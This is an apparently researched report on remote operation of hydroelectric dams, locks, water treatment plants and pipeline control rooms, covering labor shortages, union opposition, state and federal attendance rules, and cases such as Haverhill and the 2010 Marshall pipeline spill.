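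In Tennessee and Kentucky, the Nashville District planned a single control center in a training classroom, with a backup elsewhere. *LRN Hydropower Efficiency Initiative* (Edwards, 2021) stated a goal of cutting shift operators by about 50%. Six months later, *Nashville District Hydropower Remote Operations* (Edwards, 2021) described the objective as a better return on investment while "responsibly stewarding jobs and resources". The district hoped to finish by fiscal year 2030, depending on funding.

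Daniel Rabon, who manages the Corps' national hydropower program, gave the same reason in an interview with Hydro Leader, apparently from around the beginning of 2021. He described centralized control as one way to lower prices and said that in many regions the Corps' power cost about as much as power from natural gas.

Progress has been slow. Swindall (2023), in *SAD Maintenance Update*, reported that the design of the new southeastern control centers was 8% complete and that the Corps had awarded no contracts to build them. Eighteen months later, the slides for a meeting of the Southeastern Federal Power Alliance (2024) gave the same figures. Over the same period, the target for finishing the centers slipped from July 2030 to December 2031. Engineers made more progress inside the plants, where the installation of new control software went from 8% to 23% complete.

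The labor shortage these briefings mention is a shortage of engineers. Swindall listed a contract for governor repairs as on hold because of staffing constraints, and the 2024 slides listed engineer retention as a challenge. Governors regulate turbine speed, so they need to be reliable before anyone runs a plant remotely. A lack of engineers may therefore be keeping operators in their jobs longer.

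### The dispute over locks and dams

In July 2023 the Corps ordered a single national program for remote operation of its locks and dams. The main opponent has been the International Federation of Professional and Technical Engineers (IFPTE), a union with about 7,000 members at the Corps. The union had already asked a Senate committee to examine the security of remote operation (IFPTE 2022). After the order, union officials called the plan shortsighted and dangerous, and complained that Congress had little oversight of it.

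*Lock & Dam Remote Operations*, a November 2023 presentation by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, lists modernization, resilience, standard components, workplace safety and lower operating costs as benefits of remote operation, but doesn't mention difficulty in hiring operators. By then, the Corps had used cameras and sensors to operate locks from on-site control rooms for more than 20 years, and it already ran more than half of its hydropower remotely. The Corps distinguished remote operation from automation because an operator would still open and close the lock from a distance. It would assess each site separately and could decide to leave a site unchanged.

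The Corps also promised no layoffs and no forced moves. It planned to reduce staff through voluntary measures, which it said work better with more time. This protects current employees but not their posts, because a site still loses an operator when one retires and is not replaced.

In 2021, when the program was taking shape, MarineLink reported that the Corps was still calculating the recurring costs of operating locks remotely. Representative Glenn Thompson of Pennsylvania had already told Congress that remote operation would significantly reduce operating costs.

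IFPTE's *Ensuring Secure On-Site Operations for Army Corps of Engineers Hydroelectric Dams* (2024) argues that advances in AI are increasing the danger of cyberattacks by hostile governments and other groups, while remote operation gives attackers a new way in through communications networks. It adds that remote operation could eventually lead to AI making all the decisions that operators now make. The union also points to trespassers, severe weather and lost communications, and cites a 2017 study that put the cost of an unplanned closure at each of four key locks at $1 billion or more.

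The union is right that a connection to a distant control center gives attackers another target, but keeping operators on site would not remove the computers. On the Missouri, local operators normally ran the generators through the same SCADA system as the regional controller, so an attacker who got into it could have caused trouble at a fully staffed plant. An operator on site could, however, have immediately switched to a local mode and reversed what the attacker had done.

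The Corps answered that it would keep the equipment for local operation and have standby capability at the locks and a second control center. These measures would probably be enough for a failure at one site. An attack on many sites at once would be much harder to handle, because each site would need a trained person at about the same time, and a call-out system designed for occasional failures might not have enough people.

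The argument about AI decision-making is a weaker one against remote operation, because automation does not depend on where the operator sits. Steven Miles, director of the Corps' hydroelectric design center, told Hydro Leader that computers already make many adjustments to turbine output while operators monitor them. Remote operation could still make full automation easier to introduce later, since fewer jobs would be left to eliminate and the remote controls would already be in place.

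The union's draft law would have required the Corps to keep operations on site at its critical infrastructure and banned remote operation at existing dams as well as new conversions. It would also have prevented new control systems from reducing the number of federal employees doing "inherently governmental" work, which the government may not hand to contractors. If the Corps' figure of more than half refers to plants rather than generating capacity, the ban would have affected at least 38 plants. Restoring one round-the-clock post at each would take about 190 employees, assuming none has operators on site now.

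The draft also prohibited "automated operations" without defining them. Read literally, the ban could have outlawed the automatic turbine adjustment that Miles described, even with an operator in the control room. *2024 Legislative Priority* (2024), a version from the union's Chicago branch, IFPTE Local 777, left those words out of the ban itself. Local 777 also complained that the Corps had refused to give labor a seat on the program's governance board, although three national unions had asked for one.

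The Corps wanted lower costs, and the union wanted to protect its members' jobs, many of them in rural communities. Bloomberg Law's *Shift to Remote-Controlled Dams, Trains Raises Unions' Alarm* (2025) features Michael Arendt, a union official who has campaigned against the plan. He works 12-hour shifts at a lock in Alabama, and the technology would replace his job. The union branch's practical examples are harder to dismiss as self-interest. Lock workers help deckhands catch lines in bad weather, and they once rescued boaters and kept their boat from sinking inside a lock.

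### What Congress passed

Congress set conditions on remote operation rather than banning it. According to Coyle's *HR 8812 Introduced*, the House bill would have barred the Corps for ten years from beginning new remote operation at a lock or hydroelectric plant without first notifying Congress. The Southeastern Federal Power Alliance's slides listed this restriction among the concerns of the federal agency that sells the region's power, but described it as requiring congressional approval, not just notice. After giving notice the Corps could go ahead, whereas a requirement for approval would let Congress block a project by doing nothing.

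The president signed the Water Resources Development Act of 2024 on January 4, 2025, according to Stormwater's *President signs nature-based water infrastructure package* (2025). Section 1149 of the act (U.S. Congress, *118th Congress Public Law 272*) covers remote operations at Corps dams. The union IFPTE said the compromise text set requirements that the Corps must meet before using remote operation, and welcomed the final act as a win for congressional oversight. The union had therefore accepted much less than the complete ban in its draft.

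Barge companies also wanted limits. American Waterways Operators, a trade group with more than 300 member companies, asked the Corps to follow section 1149 strictly and to treat lock operation as inherently governmental. Its members had no jobs at the locks to lose, so its caution is better evidence of a safety concern than the union's. But the inherently governmental principle restricts who may operate a lock, and a federal employee could comply with it while working from a control center many miles away.

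Congress was working on another water resources act in 2026. IFPTE reported that the responsible House and Senate committees had approved their bills unanimously. In its letter supporting the House bill, IFPTE raised concerns about the Corps moving its offices, which suggests that remote operation was no longer the union's most urgent complaint.

Privately run dams come under different rules, and operating them remotely can bring more regulation. According to The Driller, Senator Ron Wyden said that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's cybersecurity rules apply only to dams that their owners manage remotely over the internet, and that dams with on-site operators had no mandatory cybersecurity requirements. In his view, owners who saved money by not keeping an operator on site had created greater cyber risks. He also criticized the commission's rules, unchanged since 2016, as too vague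 and mainly about paperwork.

### The staff cuts of 2025

The federal government created its own labor shortage in early 2025 by dismissing workers. Bellisle (2025), in *Trump's staff cuts at federal agencies overseeing US dams*, reported that the administration had cut nearly 400 workers from the Bureau of Reclamation, which supplies water and hydropower in 17 western states. The dismissed workers included staff at Grand Coulee in Washington State, the largest hydroelectric plant in North America. One of them was the only person at the plant doing her job, which included organizing training.

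The extent of the cuts at the Corps was less clear. A spokesman said the agency had received no instruction to reduce its workforce, and declined to say how many people had taken early buyouts. The head of a Pacific Northwest waterways association said more than 150 Corps workers in Portland had learned they would lose their jobs, and about 600 more in the region would probably lose theirs. In mid-March a federal judge ordered the administration to rehire dismissed probationary workers, but it said it would fight the order.

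The White House argued that a smaller workforce would respond to disasters with less bureaucracy. Dam safety officials and current employees warned that the agencies were losing people who monitored dams, checked them for cracks and seepage, and responded to emergencies. Those jobs are mostly separate from starting and stopping generators, and remote control does not replace them.

The cuts make later claims of a labor shortage harder to assess. If a dam manager adopts remote control after posts have stood empty for a year, a labor shortage will appear to be the reason. The manager may have no choice, but the posts are empty because the government chose to cut staff. The cuts could also delay remote control if they remove the engineers who install it. The southeastern plants were already short of these engineers.

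### Remotely run plants in Canada and Russia

An owner in Canada went as far as the cheapest option in the Missouri study. *Low cost operations centre for eight small hydro plants in Canada* describes how a center in Oshawa, Ontario, took over operation of 48 generating units and three high-voltage substations. The plants no longer needed local operations staff, and the investment paid for itself in less than five years. This is similar to the payback times in the Missouri study, but the Canadian plants are small, and their owner may not have had to consider a town's water supply or a role in restarting the grid.

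In May 2026, Russia began running a group of hydroelectric plants from a remote control center for the first time. The center, in the North Caucasus republic of Karachay-Cherkessia, controls three plants with a combined capacity of 55.4 megawatts, according to www1.ru's *Without a human at the controls*. Oahe Dam alone can provide more than 700 megawatts. The hydropower company RusHydro and the operator of Russia's national grid are preparing similar centers for six plants in Kabardino-Balkaria and two in Chechnya.

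Despite the article's title, operators at the new center still start and stop the generators and do the switching. The regional grid dispatch center can also send commands to the plants. In a Russian pilot project, a grid dispatcher sends a target for power output, and the plant's equipment automatically confirms that it has carried out the order. The dispatcher may be the only person involved, whereas on the Missouri, WAPA sent its schedule to an operator who could question an order before acting on it.

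## Water treatment plants and the state rules on operator attendance

The owner of an American drinking water plant usually has less freedom than the Corps of Engineers, which could decide for itself whether a dam needed an operator on site until Congress attached conditions. State governments license water operators and set the times when one must be at the plant, whereas federal rules cover pipeline controllers. A town that can't fill its operator jobs therefore needs the state's permission to leave the plant unstaffed at night, even if the equipment could run unattended.

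A 2024 Virginia law created a new way to get that permission. An operator who monitors a plant remotely can count as being in attendance if the state has approved the owner's plan.

### How scarce licensed operators are

The United States had about 131,000 water and wastewater treatment operators in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Water and Wastewater Treatment Plant and System Operators* projects that the number will fall by 7,500, or 6%, by 2035. Plants will still have vacancies if older operators retire faster than new ones qualify. Operators typically start with a high school diploma and need long training on the job, so a plant can't replace one quickly. Operators' median pay was $60,020.

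In August 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) held a meeting on recruiting and keeping water workers, according to Water Online's *EPA Convenes Roundtable Focused On Strengthening The Water Sector Workforce*. Water Online's *Trump Administration Announces $10.8 Million In Available Grant Funding* reports that the agency also offered $10.8 million in training grants. That is about $82 per working operator, which is unlikely to change the supply of operators much.

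None of these figures measures vacancies. Virginia's counties supported the 2024 law because they were having trouble hiring, according to their association, VACo, in *Water and Wastewater Facility Compliance and Modernization Bill Passes Through General Assembly*. The association gave no numbers, and it was lobbying for looser rules at the time.

The shortage appears milder in the state's own figures. Virginia had 2,283 licensed waterworks operators in May 2026, up 185 in a year, according to the Virginia Department of Health's *Operator Certification Annual Report* (2026). Part of that growth probably comes from the renewal schedule, because licenses expire in odd-numbered years and people who have left the job can stay on the list through an even-numbered one. The number still rose by 189, or about 10%, between 2023 and 2025, which is a fairer comparison.

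Virginia appears to have enough qualified people in total. It has 113 waterworks in its top two classes, where a licensed operator must be present whenever the treatment plant is running. If each has one plant that runs around the clock, and keeping one operator on duty takes five employees, these waterworks need 565 licensed operators. The state has 1,129 people with a license high enough for one of the two classes. Some of them must be managers, consultants or people who no longer work at a plant, and others work at small waterworks that could use someone with a lower license. But the margin is wide enough to suggest that the shortage is of operators in particular counties at the pay those counties offer.

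A county in that position can't solve the problem quickly by training operators. A candidate with a high school diploma needs a Class 2 license and at least three years of experience to get a Class 1 license, the highest. Only 30.5% of those who take the Class 1 exam pass it. Virginia reduced some of its education and experience requirements in January 2026, partly to help with staffing.

Small towns also pay more per resident for the same post. At the national median wage, five operators cost about $300,000 a year before benefits. That is $60 a year for each resident of a town of 5,000, but $6 in a city of 50,000. When a small town says it can't find operators, it may mean that it can't find them at a wage its residents can afford.

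### Who must be at a plant in Virginia

Virginia sorts its 1,560 regulated waterworks into six classes by size and the complexity of their treatment. The table combines the health department's count of waterworks with the minimum operator attendance set by the Virginia Administrative Code's *Classification of waterworks, operator requirements, and operator attendance*. In the table, "filtration" means the full process for cloudy water, in which the plant adds a coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together, before filtering the water.

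| Class | Waterworks | Typical plant | Minimum attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | Filtration for 50,000 people or more | Two staff whenever the plant runs, at least one of them licensed |
| 2 | 75 | Filtration for 5,000 to 50,000 people | One licensed operator whenever the plant runs |
| 3 | 44 | Filtration for fewer than 5,000 people, or simpler treatment for more | One licensed operator whenever the plant runs if it uses filtration, otherwise as Class 4 |
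| 4 | 262 | Simpler treatment for fewer than 5,000 people | Three days a week, or daily for some membrane filters |
| 5 | 277 | Little or no treatment, 400 people or more | Weekly, or twice a month without treatment |
| 6 | 864 | Little or no treatment, fewer than 400 people | Weekly, or twice a month without treatment |

About 90% of Virginia's waterworks are in Classes 4 to 6, where an operator only has to visit, so most were allowed to be unstaffed for most of the week long before the 2024 law. One operator often looks after several waterworks. The health department's records list 541 people as the designated operators of 1,549 waterworks, or nearly three each. The 83 operators with Class 4 licenses average almost five.

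The rule requiring an operator on site affects at most 157 waterworks. Mistakes are most dangerous at these plants because many of them treat river or lake water with chemicals that someone has to dose correctly. While an operator's weekly visit to a well is mainly a check that nothing has changed, river water can turn muddy within hours of a storm, and the coagulant dose then has to change too.

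### Virginia's conditions for remote attendance

The law took effect on July 1, 2024. Under the Code of Virginia's *Attendance by licensed operator* (2024), the plant must have adequate technology, and the remote operator must hold a license of the class the plant requires. The owner must submit a plan for the health department's approval showing that the operator can adequately monitor the plant remotely and manage the on-site staff. Once the department approves the plan, it must count the remote operator's time as attendance.

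The staff on site can be operators with a lower class of license, mechanics or "other staff", working under the remote operator's direct supervision. A mechanic with no operator's license could therefore be the only person in a plant that serves 50,000 people. The law doesn't specify whether someone must be there at all hours, though a plan that left the plant unstaffed would be hard to reconcile with the requirement to manage people on site.

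This arrangement mainly reduces the need for licensed operators. Suppose one remote operator is always on duty to supervise five Class 2 plants, each with one unlicensed worker on site around the clock. The plants used to need 25 licensed operators. They now need five, plus 25 unlicensed workers, which raises the total staff from 25 to 30. The owner would save money only if the on-site workers earned much less than licensed operators or went home at night. A county that can find mechanics but not operators might accept the extra cost, while one that mainly wants to cut wages would push for unstaffed plants.

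The law requires remote monitoring but not remote control, so at some plants the operator might see a falling chlorine reading and have to telephone a worker on site to adjust the pump. Any adjustment then depends on that worker. The worker can also stop the plant by hand if they know how, but they may not know when to. If the telephone and the data link fail together, nobody with the right license will be able to tell them.

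Virginia set no limit on the number of plants one person may monitor. When an owner proposes to have an operator monitor several, the department may consider, among other factors, how many the operator watches at once, whether the plants have the same owner, whether that owner employs the operator, and whether someone occasionally attends in person. A sensible limit depends on the plants, although a fixed one would be easier to enforce. Ten wells that rarely raise an alarm are less work than two filtration plants on the same river, where one storm can upset both at once.

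The department can stop counting remote monitoring as operator attendance if violations make continued operation a threat to public health. Before any violations occur, the main protection is the department's review of the plan, since the law itself doesn't require automatic shutdown, backup communications or a maximum travel time.

The same law covers waterworks that lose an operator unexpectedly. The owner has five days to name an interim operator, who can have a lower license, and ten days to submit a plan for hiring a replacement. The owner must then file monthly progress reports. An interim operator with a lower license can't monitor the plant remotely. Otherwise, the plant could have neither a fully qualified operator nor a licensed one on site.

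The Code of Virginia has a similar provision for sewage works, which lets remote monitoring count toward the hours of attendance that the state recommends. The Virginia Administrative Code repeats the test for approving a plan that covers several facilities.

### Signs of use since 2024

It is unclear whether Virginia has approved any remote monitoring plan for a waterworks. The provision was still in the Code of Virginia in June 2026, but state officials have given it little attention. In *Licensed Operator Waiver*, an October 2025 webinar on what to do after losing an operator, state officials Kronenberg and Nunn (2025) named two options for waterworks that didn't qualify for the temporary waiver. The owner could apply for a variance, which requires evidence about water quality and hardship, or ask the department to reduce the required attendance, which they warned was "not as simple as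 it sounds". Their slides didn't mention remote monitoring plans, although these would seem to suit a waterworks that has lost an operator.

The waiver is also poorly suited to an aging workforce. It covers death, long illness, dismissal for cause, resignation and similar events, and Kronenberg and Nunn explained that the department would ask whether the owner could have anticipated the vacancy. An owner can usually anticipate a retirement, so a waterworks whose operators are all nearing retirement might need remote monitoring or reduced attendance more than the waiver.

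Virginia's 2024 law allows the department to consider reduced attendance at waterworks of every class, but the state's attendance regulation, which dates from 2021, still limited this to Classes 3 to 6 in August 2026. Virginia amended other parts of its waterworks regulations in November 2025. The law takes precedence, but an owner who read only the regulation would conclude that a Class 1 plant was ineligible for reduced attendance.

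### How other states decide

South Carolina is stricter about plants that treat water from rivers and lakes. The South Carolina Department of Health and Environmental Control's *Requirements for Facility Operation/Operator of Grade at Wastewater Treatment Facilities* (2020), a memorandum that also covers drinking water, requires an operator of the appropriate grade to be at a surface-water plant whenever it is producing water for the public. At groundwater plants, an operator must check the plant at least once a day, and can do so remotely if the state has approved the equipment in writing. The distinction makes sense because water from a deep well changes little from day to day.

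The agency wrote the memorandum because plant owners thought they could get around the rule by having a trainee run a plant alone while a fully licensed operator supervised by telephone or radio. South Carolina rejected this reading of the rule. Four years later, Virginia's law allowed a similar arrangement, but required an approved plan and monitoring equipment that would show the supervisor more than a trainee could describe over the phone.

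Wisconsin lets plants run unattended if they have the right equipment and someone visits every day. The Wisconsin Administrative Code requires alarms for flooding, intruders, power failure, the failure of critical equipment, and chemical doses that are too high or too low. The owner must also name standby operators, keep an operations manual that covers the response to each alarm, and provide battery power for the control systems. Every treatment function must have a manual override so that a standby operator who comes in can run it by hand. The daily visit is meant to catch problems that no alarm covers, though one that began just after a visit could go unnoticed for nearly 24 hours.

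The Nebraska Administrative Code requires a remotely run wastewater plant to be less than one hour's travel from the operator responsible for it. The owner must also have a staffing plan and a plan for running the plant in an emergency. An operator who runs several plants from one workstation must have Class IV certification, the highest level, according to another copy of the code. Like Virginia, Nebraska relies on conditions rather than a fixed number of plants. But the travel limit applies to each plant separately. Two plants in opposite directions could each be 55 minutes from the operator and almost two hours from each other, so an operator who drove to one would be far outside the limit for the other.

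An hour is about the same response time that consultants accepted for the Missouri River dams. At a sewage works, however, untreated sewage can flow into a river for that whole hour unless the plant can hold it back, and nobody can recover it. South Carolina normally requires daily inspections of wastewater plants, but may accept weekly ones if the plant sends out complete operating data and is either simple or able to stop its discharge for long enough. Similarly, the Virginia Administrative Code requires systems that clean wastewater for reuse to have staff present while running unless they have remote monitoring and, where applicable, equipment that automatically diverts substandard water.

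### When "onsite" means online

The Florida Department of Environmental Protection's draft rule, *Treatment Plant Classification and Staffing*, would change the meaning of "onsite" for wastewater systems made up of separate treatment units under a single permit. An operator would count as onsite at one of these units while actively controlling it through an electronic control system, from any location. For ordinary plants, "onsite" would continue to mean at the plant.

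Under the draft, a licensed operator would have to check each unit electronically at least once during the week and once at the weekend. If a unit broke its limits and the operator couldn't fix it remotely, someone would have to respond within 24 hours, but this could be an unlicensed worker whom the operator supervised from elsewhere. The draft also appears to drop an existing requirement that a licensed operator staff the remote control location around the clock.

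The draft leaves its effective date blank, and it is unclear whether Florida adopted it. Some form of remote attendance is reasonable, since stationing an operator at every small unit would be absurd, but redefining "onsite" is a confusing way to permit it. A later count of systems with an onsite operator would include some that no operator had visited for months. Virginia's law has a similar effect because it counts remote monitoring as attendance, but at least the approved plan keeps the word "remote".

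### The exception for unstaffed plants

California requires a certified operator to be on site whenever a drinking water plant is running, unless the state approves an operations plan submitted by the plant's owner. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Treatment Facility Staff Certification Requirements*, the plan must show that the plant would have equally good oversight and reliability with either no operator or less qualified operators on site.

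This is a loophole because a rule about the qualifications of the person in the plant has no effect when nobody is there. An owner needs the state's approval to leave a plant empty, but has to pass the same test to replace a certified operator with a less qualified one. Unless having the less qualified worker there makes the test easier to pass, the rule gives an owner who is short of certified operators no reason to keep anyone on site at night. Virginia's law is better in this respect because it was written on the assumption that the remote operator will have someone at the plant to direct.

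California is more cautious about direct potable reuse, in which a plant purifies wastewater and sends it into the drinking water supply without first storing it in a lake or underground. The State Water Board's *Direct Potable Reuse Regulations* records that the board adopted rules for these plants in December 2023. They took effect in October 2024 and require operators with the highest level of certification, according to WateReuse California (2024), a trade association. An operator must be on site whenever the plant is running. The California Code of Regulations allows the agency in charge to ask the state to waive this requirement after 12 months if it can show that oversight and treatment would be as reliable with fewer operators or none.

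The operators' logs from the waiting period should be useful evidence, since they will show how often operators had to step in and whether an alarm or automatic shutdown would have caught the problem without them. A year without interventions would be weaker evidence, because a failure that happens once in ten years has about a 90% chance of not happening in any given year, and that failure might be the reason the state wanted an operator there.

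### Preparing the plant at Haverhill

Haverhill, Massachusetts, is an example of what a plant may need before a state will let it run unattended. The city's water department supplied more than 60,000 residents and businesses, and it was having trouble recruiting operators while its budget shrank and its costs rose. *Upgrades, Operational Enhancements Ready Plant for Remote Operations* (D'Aoust and Harris, 2008) describes the plant's conversion to remote operation. D'Aoust managed the plant, and Harris was a vice president of the engineering firm the city had hired for the work, so both had reason to present it as a success.

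In 2001, the state's environmental agency approved running the plant remotely for part of each day, subject to conditions. The upgrade project began only in 2007, and the city needed final approval during the project's second phase. The plant was running remotely some of the time by November 2008, but few towns with an immediate vacancy could wait that long.

Many of the new instruments were there to detect problems that a person in the building would have noticed. Level sensors on the floor of the chemical storage areas could detect a leak, other devices tracked the building's temperature and power supply, and cameras were used to monitor for intruders. The most important addition was a monitor that measures the electrical charge left on particles in the water after the plant has added coagulant, which shows whether the dose is too high or too low. The city programmed the pumps to correct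 the dose automatically, so the plant automated a routine adjustment as well as the monitoring.

The state required the plant to shut down automatically and send an alarm in many circumstances, including failed chemical pumps, faulty filters, cloudy water, too much or too little chlorine, the wrong acidity, excessive pressure in the pipes, fire, intruders and loss of power. New alarm software notified the staff, and the city kept the old alarm dialer as a backup. An operator could then connect to the control system over the city's network from any personal computer. The staff also trained to start and stop the plant by hand.

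Automatic shutdown makes more sense at a water plant than at many other sites. A substation that switches itself off may black out its customers at once, but a town can usually draw on stored water for some hours while an operator drives in. Once bad water has left the plant, the town can only flush the pipes and warn people to boil their water. Haverhill produced about 230,000 gallons in an average hour, so stopping quickly could keep a great deal of bad water out of the pipes. The plant could shut down automatically without waiting for an operator, who dealt with the cause afterwards.

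The machine also stopped the plant unnecessarily. Haverhill's leased telephone lines failed repeatedly, and each failure could shut down a plant that was working properly. An operator on site could have seen that only the communications had failed. The city replaced the lines with radio links to its remote sites.

Haverhill might have saved some labor without running its plant remotely. The plant produced an average of about 5.5 million gallons a day and could treat 12 million, so in principle it could have made a day's water in about 11 hours and shut down overnight. Plants in Virginia, South Carolina and California could do the same without an exception, because those states' attendance rules apply only while a plant is running. Shutting down overnight would require large storage tanks, and production would still have to run longer in a hot summer. Filters tend to work less well just after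 a restart. But for a town short of two or three operators, more storage might be simpler than a long program of installing alarms and getting approvals.

In Virginia, a plant of Haverhill's size and type would be in Class 1 and need two people on site whenever it ran, unless the state approved an exception. In South Carolina, a surface-water plant like Haverhill's would need an operator on site whenever it ran. The equipment that met Massachusetts's requirements would not have been enough by itself in either state.

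Haverhill was responding partly to a labor shortage, but the project also had a budget motive, and its managers reported no vacancy figures. They described reassigning staff, mostly to preventive maintenance, and didn't mention layoffs, which fits a department with too few people for its work. Remote running may also have benefited the plant, because operators who had spent their shifts watching gauges now had time to service the pumps.

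### Water quality in the unattended hours

There is little direct evidence on whether remote operation affects drinking water quality. D'Aoust and Harris reported more efficient operation but gave no water quality results and no count of violations before or after the change. Virginia's health department reports that more than 99% of its waterworks have a properly licensed operator, but that figure does not depend on whether the operator is in the plant or at home.

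A state could compare water quality during attended and unattended hours at the same plant at fairly low cost, because many plants already record cloudiness and chlorine continuously. A fair comparison would have to account for unattended hours being mostly at night, when people use less water and no chemical deliveries arrive. It would also need data from many plants over several years to show anything about rare failures.

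Since November 2025, the Virginia Register of Regulations' *Waterworks Regulations* (2025) have required owners to tell the state about a chemical release or a critical equipment failure within two hours of discovering it. If the state also recorded whether an operator was on site, it could compare how often attended and unattended plants failed and how long each failure lasted. Meeting the deadline doesn't show that the response was fast, because the two hours begin when someone discovers the failure, which could be the following morning at an unattended plant with a faulty sensor.

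## Pipelines, control rooms and remotely operated valves

Unlike state rules for water plants, federal pipeline rules deal with the control room rather than the site. They cover controllers' training, rest and access to information, but let each company decide whether to station anyone at the pumps and valves.

No company could staff a long pipeline the way the Corps of Engineers staffed its dams. In 2009 the United States had about 170,000 miles of pipeline for oil and other hazardous liquids and 295,000 miles for long-distance gas, according to the federal Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA). Most of that is buried pipe with nothing to operate. The equipment that might need staff includes the pump stations that move liquids, the compressor stations that move gas, and the valves that can seal off a section.

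### What a controller can see and move

A pipeline controller's screen shows pressures, flow rates, tank levels, valve positions and which pumps are running. PHMSA's *Control Room Management Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2018) also includes among its examples of safety-related information whether a station is under local control and whether anyone is inside a normally unstaffed station.

From the same desk, the controller can start and stop pumps, open and close valves and divert the flow, according to PHMSA's *Fact Sheet* on remote control centers. The commands travel through SCADA and an RTU, much as they do to a substation. But the controller can operate a valve remotely only if it has a motor or similar device and a communications link. For other valves, the controller must telephone someone to go and turn them by hand. Controllers don't always know which valves these are. PHMSA's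 examples of equipment problems that companies should learn from include the discovery of a hand-operated valve on the main line that the controllers didn't know about.

In some control rooms, SCADA can monitor the pipeline but can't send commands, so the controller reads the instruments and directs field crews by telephone. PHMSA still regards this person as controlling the pipeline because the crews act on the controller's instructions.

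Leaks are harder to monitor than pressure. On many oil pipelines, software compares the volume going in with the volume coming out and raises an alarm if they don't match. The comparison is unreliable when the pipe isn't full. If a pocket of vapor forms in the line (engineers call this column separation), oil pumped in fills the pocket instead of coming out at the far end, which can look much like a leak on the screen.

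### The control room rule of 2009

PHMSA issued its control room rule in December 2009. Congress had ordered it after the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, studied oil spills in which controllers were slow to respond to signs of a leak.

The rule defines a controller as a qualified person who monitors and controls a pipeline's safety-related operations through SCADA from a control room, and who has authority over those operations and is accountable for them. Technicians who turn valves on a controller's instructions are not controllers, and neither are station workers who operate only the equipment at their own station. Other federal rules cover these workers' qualifications, but the control room rule does not require a company to have any of them on site.

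The main duties concern four matters:

- **Fatigue.** Shifts must leave controllers enough time for eight hours of continuous sleep, and each company must set a maximum number of working hours.
- **Handover.** The company must record each change of controller and specify what the outgoing controller has to pass on.
- **Alarms.** Every month, the company must look for safety-related readings that have stopped updating, alarms that staff have switched off, and false alarms. It must check the alarm settings every year.
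- **Field staff.** Workers in the field must contact the control room in an emergency and whenever they make a change that affects its work.

PHMSA did not set the maximum hours itself, but it suggests that controllers on night or irregular shifts work no more than 65 hours in any seven days and 14 in any 24 hours. A company short of controllers could stay within the weekly limit for a long time, since even three people sharing a round-the-clock post would each average 56 hours a week.

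The final rule was weaker than PHMSA's proposal in several ways. The agency dropped extra fatigue checks for controllers who work alone, after the gas distribution industry argued that its safety record showed one controller was enough. It also dropped a requirement for controllers to visit a sample of the sites they run, because it considered a visit unlikely to give them lasting, detailed knowledge of how the equipment works or fails.

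That reasoning is hard to reconcile with another PHMSA decision. The agency exempted liquefied natural gas plants partly because their controllers can walk to the equipment within minutes and so understand it better than most pipeline controllers do. If regular contact with equipment teaches controllers how it fails, pipeline controllers need a substitute. For that, the rule relies on simulations and on training in how the pipeline behaves.

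A control room that handles only local gas distribution to fewer than 250,000 customers, or gas transmission without compressor stations, is subject to little more than the fatigue and record-keeping requirements. Companies usually staff control rooms continuously because the product flows day and night, but PHMSA's guidance allows for rooms that are unattended part of the time.

PHMSA later added requirements for people who can overrule a controller. In the agency's view, anyone who directs a controller's specific actions is in control of the pipeline and must be qualified for that role. *Control room management*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), shows that the version for liquid pipelines was still in force in August 2026 and had not been amended since 2017.

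### Several pipelines at one desk

The rule does not limit how many pipelines one controller may run. PHMSA has no standard measure of workload, no maximum number of alarms per shift and no fixed time for responding to an alarm. Each company must set its own criteria and review every controller's work once a year, including telephone calls, visitors and paperwork as well as alarms. A company can't justify a workload simply by showing that the workload has been the same for years. A controller can work at several desks after qualifying for the tasks at each.

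A pipeline company decides for itself how much work its controllers can handle and has to justify that decision only when an inspector asks, whereas the owner of a Virginia water plant needs state approval for a remote monitoring plan. The company can therefore suit the workload to the pipeline, since a long line that runs steadily may need less attention than a short one with many deliveries. But this also makes a company that is short of staff the first judge of whether its controllers have too much to do.

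The rules have no special requirements for control-room mergers either. PHMSA had proposed requiring companies to plan controllers' training before a merger or acquisition changed the controllers' responsibilities. It dropped the requirement because such plans cover much that is unrelated to control rooms, and because other duties would apply anyway. For example, a company that adds pipelines to a controller's desk must consider whether the extra alarms could overwhelm the controller.

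### Edmonton and Anchorage

Enbridge, a Canadian company, moved control of its pipelines into a single center in Edmonton, Alberta, between April 2000 and the end of 2001. The project cost 8 million Canadian dollars, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Centralized control improves operating efficiency*. The center's liquids desks covered 15 pipelines, some of them 1,100 miles long, and Enbridge expanded the project to include a gas transmission system and a gas distribution network. The benefit was efficiency, as the article's title indicates. The project's listed goals were to finish on time and on budget without shutdowns or accidents, and did not include addressing a shortage of controllers.

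Later staffing figures also show little sign of a shortage. According to the NTSB, Enbridge had 89 controllers at the start of 2007 and 117 in July 2010, an increase of 31%. Support staff rose from 15 to 37. Enbridge evidently found the extra people it needed as it added pipelines, although some controllers told investigators that average experience had fallen. With 22 controllers on duty at a time, the company employed 5.3 for each seat, slightly more than the usual five.

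These figures show that a merged control room can keep growing, but they come from too long after the merger to show how many jobs it eliminated. As in Shanghai's merged substation control rooms, the larger risk was that more equipment depended on one room and one set of procedures.

The company that runs the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline moved its control room from the Valdez terminal, where the pipeline ends, to Anchorage without merging it with another. The Valdez building had a leaky ceiling and too little supporting infrastructure for an upgrade, according to Alyeska Pipeline's *2007*, a company history. Ragsdale (2008), in *Operator shifts monitors to Anchorage*, reports that the Anchorage control room took over on January 23, 2008, after more than five years of planning and about ten days in which both sites shared the work. The building seems to have been the main reason for the move,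 and there is no sign that a labor shortage played a part. But the move put the controllers, who had worked among the terminal's tanks and meters, about 300 miles away by road.

### Seventeen hours at Marshall

In July 2010, Enbridge's controllers in Edmonton failed for more than 17 hours to recognize that a pipeline had burst in Michigan. PHMSA had already issued its control room rule, but companies had until the following year to write the required procedures.

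The 30-inch oil pipeline burst in a wetland near Marshall at 5:58 p.m. on July 25, while a controller was shutting it down for a planned ten-hour stop. The nearest pump station, 0.6 miles upstream, shut down automatically. Several alarms appeared almost at once, and a leak alarm followed within minutes. A leak-detection software analyst blamed column separation. The leak alarm then cleared, as it always did once the oil stopped flowing, and the controller was no longer concerned.

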